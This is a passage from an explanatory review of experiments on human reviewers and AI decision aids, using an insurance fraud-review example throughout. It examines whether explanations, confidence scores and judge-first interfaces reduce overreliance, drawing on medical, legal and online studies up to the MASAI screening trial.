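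According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone, recommendations without explanations brought evaluators' decisions closer to the experts', and adding a rationale removed the improvement. Most of the difference came from rejections. Evaluators were especially likely to follow the model when it recommended rejecting a proposal and explained why. They let through fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but turned down substantially more that the experts wanted to advance.

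Evaluators agreed with the model about 75% of the time whether or not it gave a rationale, compared with 54% for those who never saw its recommendations. The rationales therefore seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed. If an insurer started showing rationales to its specialists and tracked only its override rate, the rate could stay the same and the insurer could miss that the specialists were refusing more honest claims.

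In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the rationales work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed more when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. A language model can easily write a rationale with both qualities for a wrong recommendation.

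The published accounts differ on whether AI advice with rationales helped. In their 2025 conference abstract, Lane and colleagues report that evaluators did better with either kind of AI advice than with none, and that rationales brought no further gain. In the 2026 accounts, only the bare recommendations helped. Neither version is evidence that rationales improved decisions. The benchmark is also limited, because four experts can be wrong about an early-stage idea and nobody yet knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

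The researchers suggest that written explanations might suit fraud detection, where an organisation may want its reviewers to be cautious. But if the specialist reviewing the water damage claim becomes readier to refuse claims, the insurer loses less to fraud while honest customers are denied money they are owed.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many earlier studies seemed to show that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. In one study, people estimating house prices were off by $331,000 on average when they worked alone and by $232,000 when they had the AI and its explanations. The AI by itself was off by $200,000.

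A study can also overstate the benefit of explanations by leaving out bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain, but the researchers tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. The explanations could have persuaded people to accept that advice without helping them judge whether it was correct.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 participants online, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted influential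 words in the review or gave a short argument for an answer to the law school question.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. When an explanation was added, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations brought no significant improvement over the confidence score on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them.

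Although the average difference was small, explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues think participants may have learned to discount the AI after seeing a few of them.

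The researchers also tried showing arguments for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people less willing to accept doubtful answers, as intended, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. On the reviews, 18 of the 25 low-confidence answers were right, so people who just became more suspicious would have rejected right answers as well as wrong ones.

This experiment is encouraging for people who want to do without explanations, because a confidence score gave participants most of the available benefit and can be displayed without anyone understanding the model. But the model's original scores for the reviews were poor, and Bansal and colleagues had to recalibrate them first. An insurer that shows its specialists an inflated confidence score of 97% can't expect the same result.

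### Doctors with biased and unbiased advice

Most participants in such experiments are online workers with little at stake, so studies of doctors deserve more weight. Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) asked 457 American clinicians to judge how likely it was that each of several hospital patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some cases, the clinicians saw an AI model's predictions, either alone or with a heat map of the chest X-ray.

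The researchers deliberately biased some of the predictions, for instance by having the model rely on a patient's age or weight. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Biased predictions reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When biased predictions came with heat maps, which gave clinicians a chance to notice that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops is small enough to be due to chance.

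Heat maps added little to ordinary advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps wasn't statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the conditions in that order, so practice may account for part of the increase. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

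Written reasoning looks better than heat maps in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and a short description. A control group had no AI. The other groups saw the output of GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

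Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis, and 12.2 points more accurate than the control group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Their data only partly support this. GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, with 80% of diagnoses correct instead of 75%, so those radiologists also got better advice. An advantage remained after statistical adjustment for this. But in cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's help mattered more.

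The radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when they saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning apparently didn't make them much better at catching errors, although the comparison rests on only four or five wrong diagnoses in each format. The reasoning may have made them more confident in correct diagnoses, which is useful but isn't the benefit Spitzer and colleagues emphasise.

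The ranked list did worst. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed that diagnosis 63% of the time if the justification was sound and 80% if it wasn't. The list of five may have looked complete and discouraged them from thinking of a sixth, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. Conformal prediction also produces shortlists, which could have the same effect on a reviewer.

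AI explanations may also mislead people assessing skin conditions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a Nature Medicine study in which primary care physicians and laypeople looked at images of skin. The article reports that adding explanations to the AI's recommendation could do more harm than good in some situations.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

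Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest why so many experiments find no benefit from explanations. A reviewer can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, which takes almost no effort. An explanation makes checking more attractive only if it saves a good deal of work, and in many experiments it didn't. For instance, someone verifying an AI's explanation of a reading passage has to read the passage, and by then could have answered the question unaided.

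Five studies with 731 participants tested this account using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct, and the AI suggested an exit. Its suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to the accuracy of people working alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted route to it. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

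In the small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and got more answers right. Solving a maze that large is laborious, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is fairly easy.

People who had to trace written directions ("left, up, right") through the maze accepted about as many wrong answers from the AI as people who got no explanation, and more than people who saw the same route as a highlighted line. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos compares this kind of explanation to that of a professor who does something complicated and then explains it in a complicated way.

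When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. This design is unrealistic for most purposes, though, because software that can detect an illegal move could reject the answer without human review.

In a study with 114 participants, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The chance that a reviewer simply copies the AI therefore depends partly on how much work checking takes and whether the organisation rewards it. An insurer that pays its specialists by the number of files they close gives them an incentive to agree with the score. Cognitive forcing changes the trade-off between checking and accepting by making it harder to accept an answer without thinking.

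The maze experiments also help to show what kind of explanation a reviewer needs. The AI was simulated, so the route revealed no reasoning, but it helped because people could use it to test the answer. Suppose the insurer's specialist gets a SHAP chart attributing much of the 91% score to the age of the policy. The specialist can't tell from the chart whether the claim is honest, and still has to read the whole file. But if the system flags that an invoice on page 4 is dated two weeks before the reported leak, the specialist can check page 4.

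That pointer would be useful even if the invoice had nothing to do with the score. To help catch errors, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the model, as long as it leads to evidence that the reviewer can check. American law, however, requires the reasons a lender gives for a refusal to be the actual reasons.

An unbroken route through a maze proves that the exit is correct, but a suspicious invoice in a claims file doesn't prove fraud, because the plumber may have typed the wrong date. A specialist who checks only what the system points out could confirm every detail it flags and still miss evidence against fraud. Organisations that ask a language model to cite pages from the file would need to test whether reviewers open the other pages.

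An explanation also has to give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations added little to what they could get from the text and the AI's prediction. Most people already know that "delicious" is praise. The paper suggests first running a pilot without explanations to find out what information people are missing. An insurer could do this by having specialists decide a sample of old claims unaided and looking at where they go wrong.

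Presenting evidence on both sides helps with only some errors. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a language model to report illegal online content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The experiment compared conventional explanations with "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against possible answers instead of defending one. Evaluative AI was most effective at limiting the damage from near misses, where the AI's answer was wrong but close to the right one. The researchers found no evidence that it helped when the AI's answer was too broad, an error that could lead a platform to take down more than it should.

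### Results across many experiments

In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Explanations did not significantly change how well the combination performed.

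That average covers very different tasks, and it uses a demanding standard. An insurer may have to involve a person for legal reasons even if the AI would be more accurate alone. The insurer then needs to know whether specialists do better with explanations than without them, and the studies have found mixed results.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Researchers had tried various ways to improve this, including explanations. Seven studies reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. The review counts studies without pooling effect sizes, so a large experiment has no more influence than a small one. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, which leaves little evidence about experienced specialists.

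Vasconcelos and colleagues' account could explain much of this disagreement, since the explanations in these studies varied in how easy they were to check. But their direct evidence comes from experiments with mazes, and few of the other experiments measured how much effort checking took. Researchers have yet to test this plausible account properly on decisions like insurance claims.

### Purposes that accuracy doesn't measure

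Nearly all of these experiments measure whether a reviewer reaches the right answer. They therefore test whether explanations help reviewers find errors, but provide little evidence about the other purposes of explanations.

Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which people saw an AI's recommendations with explanations that highlighted either gender or features relevant to the task. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others, and the explanations didn't lead to fairer decisions. A reviewer who sees that a model used gender has reason to be suspicious, but can't tell from one case whether the model got it wrong.

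Explanations can raise people's trust more easily than their accuracy. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote to accompany technical charts about another model's output. The explanations increased people's trust in all seven scenarios, and the increase was statistically significant in six. These ratings measure how people feel about a system, and people can find a rationale convincing without deciding any better, as the evaluators at MIT Solve showed. An insurer that judged its explanations by a satisfaction survey would probably keep the persuasive ones, even if they didn't improve decisions.

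No refused applicant or policyholder took part in the proposal, maze or radiology studies, so those studies could not test whether a reason helps such people challenge a mistake. The policyholder knows things that the specialist doesn't, such as when the pipe burst and who came to repair it. Even if a rationale doesn't make the specialist more accurate, it might let the policyholder point out that the insurer has misread a date.

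But the reason would have to answer the right question. Martens and colleagues distinguish between asking why a system denied someone credit and asking why that person isn't creditworthy, and note that even experienced data scientists confuse the two. For the water-damage claim, a SHAP chart answers only the first kind of question, about why the system produced its result.

One experiment, the study of illegal content, assessed users' reasons as well as their answers. Independent coders rated the explanations that users wrote for their reports. Evaluative AI didn't reliably make these explanations clearer or more complete when the AI was wrong, even where it helped users reach the right decision. An organisation that relies on reviewers to explain decisions to customers can't assume that an interface that improves the decisions will also improve the explanations.

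Accuracy also can't settle whether people are entitled to reasons. If Lazar is right that an organisation's power over people is legitimate only when it explains its decisions, it owes them explanations even if these don't help reviewers. Researchers could at least measure recourse by sending one group of refused policyholders the specific grounds for refusal and another group a standard letter, then comparing how many wrongful refusals each group managed to overturn.

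## Experiments on interfaces that make reviewers judge for themselves

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether decisions improve with cognitive forcing, such as hiding the 91% fraud score until the specialist has judged the claim. In a much-cited experiment from 2021, people caught more of the AI's mistakes when the interface made them think first. In a trial published in November 2026, doctors who judged first did no better overall than doctors who saw the AI's answer at once.

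### How a wrong label can appear to prove itself

Reviewers who act on an AI's label also influence what evidence they see afterwards. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered.

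The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, so the physicians were almost exactly right about the drug's effect on the others but overrated it where the label had led them to expect more.

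In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated it at 68 for one group and 47 for the other, when the correct rating was zero.

The number of patients treated may explain how this happens. In the second experiment, an average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. The same physician treated about 11 of the other 30 and saw about 8 recover. The physician therefore saw about twice as many recoveries in the first group, although the recovery rate was the same. To find out that the drug was useless, the physician had to compare treated and untreated patients, but had left only about seven untreated in the first group.

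An insurer's specialists could make the same mistake. If they mainly investigate claims with high fraud scores, they will find most of their fraud among those claims even if the score is worthless.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease or how the AI was tested. The researchers did not compare AI labels with labels from another source, and their earlier experiment with members of the public produced the same pattern, so these results are evidence more about the influence of labels in general than about AI.

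People may also follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated defendants' risk of reoffending with help from an algorithm. Participants followed the algorithm more when it predicted a high risk for a black defendant or a low risk for a white one. Hiding a score doesn't remove a prejudice the reviewer already had.

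### Whether it matters that the advice comes from an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did test whether teachers respond differently to a mark from an AI than to one from a colleague. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. A checklist stated which of the student's five answers were right, so anyone could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 in one version, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 in the other, which made it too generous.

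When teachers saw a mark that was too harsh, their own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one if the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points away if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

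A third of a point is a small effect, and the anchor itself had a larger one. Even with the checklist in front of them, teachers who thought a colleague had marked the work removed only about half of a three-point error. The asymmetry still matters for an insurer, because a high fraud score resembles a harsh mark. If specialists behave like these teachers, they will be most reluctant to correct the AI when its mistake hurts the customer.

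Goulas and colleagues think teachers let the harsh marks stand because they credited the AI with ability and responsibility. That explanation is doubtful because teachers in both versions rated the AI as less able than a colleague, and gave these ratings only after marking the work. The effect also appeared larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Those comparisons are very uncertain, but they give an insurer no reason to assume that its most technically confident specialists will be its best reviewers.

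### The meal experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) started from the theory that explanations often fail because people rarely weigh each one. According to this theory, checking takes effort, so people form a general impression of whether the AI is any good and follow or ignore it accordingly. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* cites an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. The experiment therefore tried to make the effort of checking harder to avoid.

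The experiment's 199 participants, all online workers in the United States, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that had little carbohydrate.

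Each participant worked with two of several designs. In one, there was no AI. In two others, the AI's suggestion appeared at once, with an explanation that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour match of each proposed replacement. One of these two also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three designs used the same explanation but added a forcing step:

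- Participants answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
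| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who removed the right ingredient, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also didn't improve accuracy over all the meals. The AI was wrong in a quarter of them, so the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72% to about 67%. It may have made people warier of good advice as well as bad.

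The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives an insurer no basis for choosing between asking for a first judgement, imposing a delay and offering the score on request. It also tested forcing only as an addition to explanations. Whenever the AI was wrong, the main source of carbohydrate was missing from its list of recognised ingredients. A participant could therefore spot the error by comparing the list with the picture, but a specialist who sees only a score of 91% has nothing comparable to check.

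Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, but their evidence is mainly a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people did best with designs that they liked and trusted less and found harder. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but on average they didn't trust or like them significantly less than the designs with immediate explanations. People who catch a system making mistakes have good reason to trust it less, so doing well may partly explain the lower ratings.

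Only people who enjoy demanding mental work, as measured by a short questionnaire, clearly disliked forcing. Their trust fell from 3.9 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, while trust didn't change among people who enjoy such work less. They also appeared to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of them who got both choices right from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier first choice, so the experiment gives only limited support to the worry that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think.

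Professionals may object less than online workers do. In interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of physicians who had tried an AI decision aid preferred to finish their own assessment before using the system's recommendation to question it. When they could no longer follow the reasons for a recommendation, they often went back to their own assessment.

### Verdicts before and after the AI's answer

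Agudo and colleagues looked more closely at the timing of AI advice. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. An AI's assessment matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants confirmed or changed the AI's assessment and then gave their own judgement. The other half judged first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it.

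In the case the AI got wrong, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen its assessment. This is good evidence that seeing a wrong suggestion makes people's judgements worse and that hiding it prevents this. But seeing the assessment first helped in the two cases the AI got right, where 63% of the people who saw it first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged alone.

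Then the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment, and most of their advantage disappeared. 43% of them gave the right final verdict, compared with 34% of the other group when they confirmed or changed the assessment. That difference could easily be chance. Only 25 of the 150 ended up agreeing with the AI outright, but many others settled on "medium", which was also wrong. An insurer that counted only full agreement with its fraud model would miss this kind of influence.

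The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and a finer scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who hadn't yet seen the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 on average. People who had seen it gave an average of 28, so the assessment still affected their judgement after it had left the screen.

### The heart-sound trial

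The most serious evidence against judging first comes from medicine. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The paper calls all of them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

The participants first read that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it. The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth. Half the participants saw its one-word recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence before they saw the recommendation. They could then listen again before giving a final answer.

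Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. The AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so every wrong final answer agreed with it. People who judged first therefore agreed with the AI in 48% of these cases, compared with 35% for people who saw its answer first.

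Participants could still do the task, as their first judgements, made without the AI, were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. But their confidence in those judgements fell as the AI got worse, and fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. Judging first may have encouraged this by showing them every time they disagreed with a supposedly excellent AI.

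Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

In the last block, the researchers deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra warning that the system had failed, so the effects of the mismatch and the bad advice can't be separated. The groups were also small, and their scores varied a lot. Based on the published averages and spreads, a gap as large as the one in that block (52% against 65%) would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the order of advice made no difference. Over all four blocks, the two groups did about equally well. The trial is therefore better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

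### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that people in the meal experiment could compare a list of ingredients with a picture, while those in the heart-sound trial got only the word "normal" or "abnormal", which they could accept or reject but not examine. This fits the finding of Vasconcelos and colleagues that people catch more errors when checking takes little effort. If this is the main reason, forcing reviewers to judge for themselves works best when they also have evidence they can check, and won't help much when they see only a score.

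Another reason is that the comparisons differ. Agudo and colleagues got their large effect by measuring judgements that people made before seeing the AI's answer, whereas the heart-sound trial and the meal experiment measured final answers. When Agudo and colleagues also looked at final verdicts, the benefit of judging first was no longer statistically significant. An insurer that adopts this design will get a good record of what the specialist thought independently, but can't rely on it to protect the final decision.

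In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies of explanations used a sequential procedure, in which people normally answer before seeing the advice and again after it. The results of those studies were still mixed, which is further evidence that making a first judgement isn't enough.

The relative skill of people and AI matters too. The formula for the cost of a review, set out earlier for choosing a threshold, includes r, the chance that a reviewer simply adopts the AI's answer. If a forcing step lowers r by an amount d, the expected saving per reviewed claim is:

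L × d × [(1 − p) − h]

Here L is the loss from a wrong decision, p is the chance that the AI is right and h is the reviewer's own error rate. The saving is positive only if the AI is more likely to be wrong than the reviewer. In the meal experiment, people working alone removed the right ingredient 42% of the time, while the AI was right 75% of the time, so it isn't surprising that more independence brought no overall gain.

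Suppose forcing lowers copying by 16 percentage points, as much as acceptance of wrong ingredients fell in the meal experiment. With a loss of €400 per error and a specialist who is wrong in 5% of cases, forcing saves an average of €22.40 on a claim where the AI has a 60% chance of being right, €6.40 where it has an 85% chance, and €2.56 on the water-damage claim, which has a score of 91%. Above 95%, forcing loses money. If it instead raised copying by about 12 points, the gap in the last block of the heart-sound trial, it would cost the insurer about €5 on the claim at 85%.

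These figures only illustrate the formula, because nobody knows how far results from meals or heart sounds carry over to insurance claims. They still support a suggestion by Buçinca and colleagues to use forcing only for the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would also spare reviewers much of the extra effort.

However, relative skill can't explain the results of the last block of the heart-sound trial. The AI was always wrong in that block, so independent judgment should have helped more there than anywhere else. The participants had already shown that they could classify the sounds without help, but they had no reason to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

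### Showing how confident the system is

A displayed confidence score might give reviewers that reason. If the screen shows that the AI is only 55% sure, a reviewer who disagrees has less cause for self-doubt. The best evidence for this is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which a recalibrated score brought most of the available benefit. In the meal experiment, however, a message giving the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference to people who already had its explanation.

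The 96% in the heart-sound trial described the system as a whole rather than its confidence in a single case, and it was badly out of date by the second block. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and learned that the program was right 68% of the time. Only a minority changed their answers. The stated accuracy would be a natural explanation for the difference between the two experiments, but they used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

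An insurer could therefore replace the vendor's accuracy figure with its own record of the model's recent accuracy on claims with similar scores. This would help only if the record kept up with changes in the model's accuracy. After a sudden failure, the record would mislead reviewers until enough outcomes had come in. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, are better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor treating one patient at a time.

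Training could give reviewers a more detailed picture of the system than any single percentage. *Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to AI advice, proposes starting with test cases chosen to show where the system is strong and weak. It calls how to do this in practice an open research question.

### Asking for assumptions, counter-evidence and reasons

Other designs show people the AI's answer and then ask them a question about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 online participants who reviewed AI-written plans, and drafts based on those plans, for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The researchers had planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans.

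After seeing a plan and its draft, one group of participants had to identify an assumption behind at least one step, either by choosing from a list or by writing their own. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. All participants then gave written feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the errors.

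People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted the most, a significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the people who had no extra question, so the experiment doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

The accuracy results are even harder to interpret because they depend on the analysis. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the simple averages, but the least accurate in a statistical model that adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants. In that model, its odds of being right were less than half those of the group without a question. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless recommend the assumptions question. An organisation would do better to test it before relying on it. Staff preferences are also a poor basis for choosing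 between such questions, because participants rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful although it produced no significant improvement.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how these questions might help. Participants who had gone straight to the draft went back to steps of the plan they had skipped, and often to the source material. For the insurer's specialist, the equivalent would be going back to the plumber's report.

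A related design withholds part of the explanation so that people have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. In both tasks a person can check a suggestion fairly quickly, but checking a suspicion of fraud tends to take longer.

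Presenting evidence for and against each answer targets confirmation bias more directly, because it shows reviewers facts they might not have looked for. But the results were mixed in both the experiment by Bansal and colleagues and the one on reporting illegal content.

The last measure is to require reviewers to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI. Many interfaces make agreeing easier. In the one that Agudo and colleagues built, modelled on a risk tool used in Spanish prisons, participants could confirm the AI's assessment with a single click, but changing it opened a further list of options. If specialists also have to justify every disagreement to a manager, agreeing becomes the easiest way to close a file, unless they have to give a reason for that too.

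The mechanism is plausible, but none of these experiments isolates it. Written reasons could become a formality, like the operators' logs that Bainbridge described, or lead people to defend a view they took from the AI. Requiring reasons might work better if each one had to cite something in the file other than the score.

### A review screen for the water-damage claim

The insurer could combine these measures on one screen. In the ratings below, "strong" means experiments consistently support the specific effect, "mixed" means results conflict or come only from very different tasks, and "untested" means none of the experiments described here tests the measure on its own.

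1. The specialist opens the file and sees no score, coloured flag or recommendation. The evidence that this protects the first judgement is strong, because both experiments by Agudo and colleagues found that a wrong suggestion distorted the judgements of people who had seen it. Simply receiving the claim may still hint at a high score, so the insurer could mix in some ordinary claims, which is untested.

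2. The specialist enters a probability of fraud, say 20%, and notes the main evidence on each side and one thing still to check, such as whether the plumber confirms the visit. This is meant to counter confirmation bias by making the specialist look for evidence against a first hunch. It is untested.

3. The screen saves that estimate and reveals the 91%, together with the share of recent claims with similar scores that turned out to be fraudulent. The evidence that judging first improves the final decision is mixed, since the meal experiment and the heart-sound trial disagree. The evidence for displaying confidence is mixed too.

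4. The screen points to pages that support the suspicion, such as an invoice with an odd date, and to pages that count against it, such as the plumber's report. The evidence is mixed. Pointers that were quick to check helped people in large mazes, but nobody knows whether they would help with a claims file.

5. The specialist decides whether to pay, refuse or investigate further. Each option takes the same number of clicks and requires a sentence that cites something in the file other than the score. This is untested. If it works, it also gives the policyholder a ground for refusal to dispute.

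6. If the specialist has moved a long way towards the score without citing anything new, a colleague who has seen neither the score nor the first estimate reviews the claim. This targets the stage at which participants in the Spanish experiment and the heart-sound trial abandoned correct judgements. It is untested, and it costs a second review.

7. Some months later, the specialist sees how claims turned out at every level of score, including a random sample of low-scoring claims that the insurer investigated anyway. The physicians in the drug experiments had too few untreated patients in one group to make a good comparison, and the sample would provide one. It is untested, and those physicians also ignored useful evidence that they did have, so the screen should display the comparison instead of leaving specialists to work it out.

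Nobody has tested the seven steps together. In the study of AI-written plans, answering two questions was no better than answering one. The insurer should therefore add the steps one at a time and use planted cases to measure whether each helps specialists catch more errors.

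## Field trials of systems that send only some cases to people

Breast screening provides the best field evidence on using a score to decide how much human attention a case gets. In a large randomised trial in Sweden, radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings when an AI system scored each scan first. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial did not test whether hospitals can do without human readers.

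### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because a second reader finds cancers that the first misses. Reading every scan twice is a lot of work when screening finds cancer in only five or six women per 1,000, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether a risk score could pick out the scans that need a second reader.

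*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which software randomly assigned each woman, after her scan, to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers. In the AI group, the commercial system Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The scale is meant to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but only 7% scored 10, so 92% of scans had a single reader. The system failed to score the remaining 1%, which went through standard reading.

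Radiologists could see the score when they read the scan, unlike participants in the judge-first experiments. Lång and colleagues chose this design hoping to use the bias that a score creates. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew were low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on scans they knew were high-risk. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the scan without the marks.

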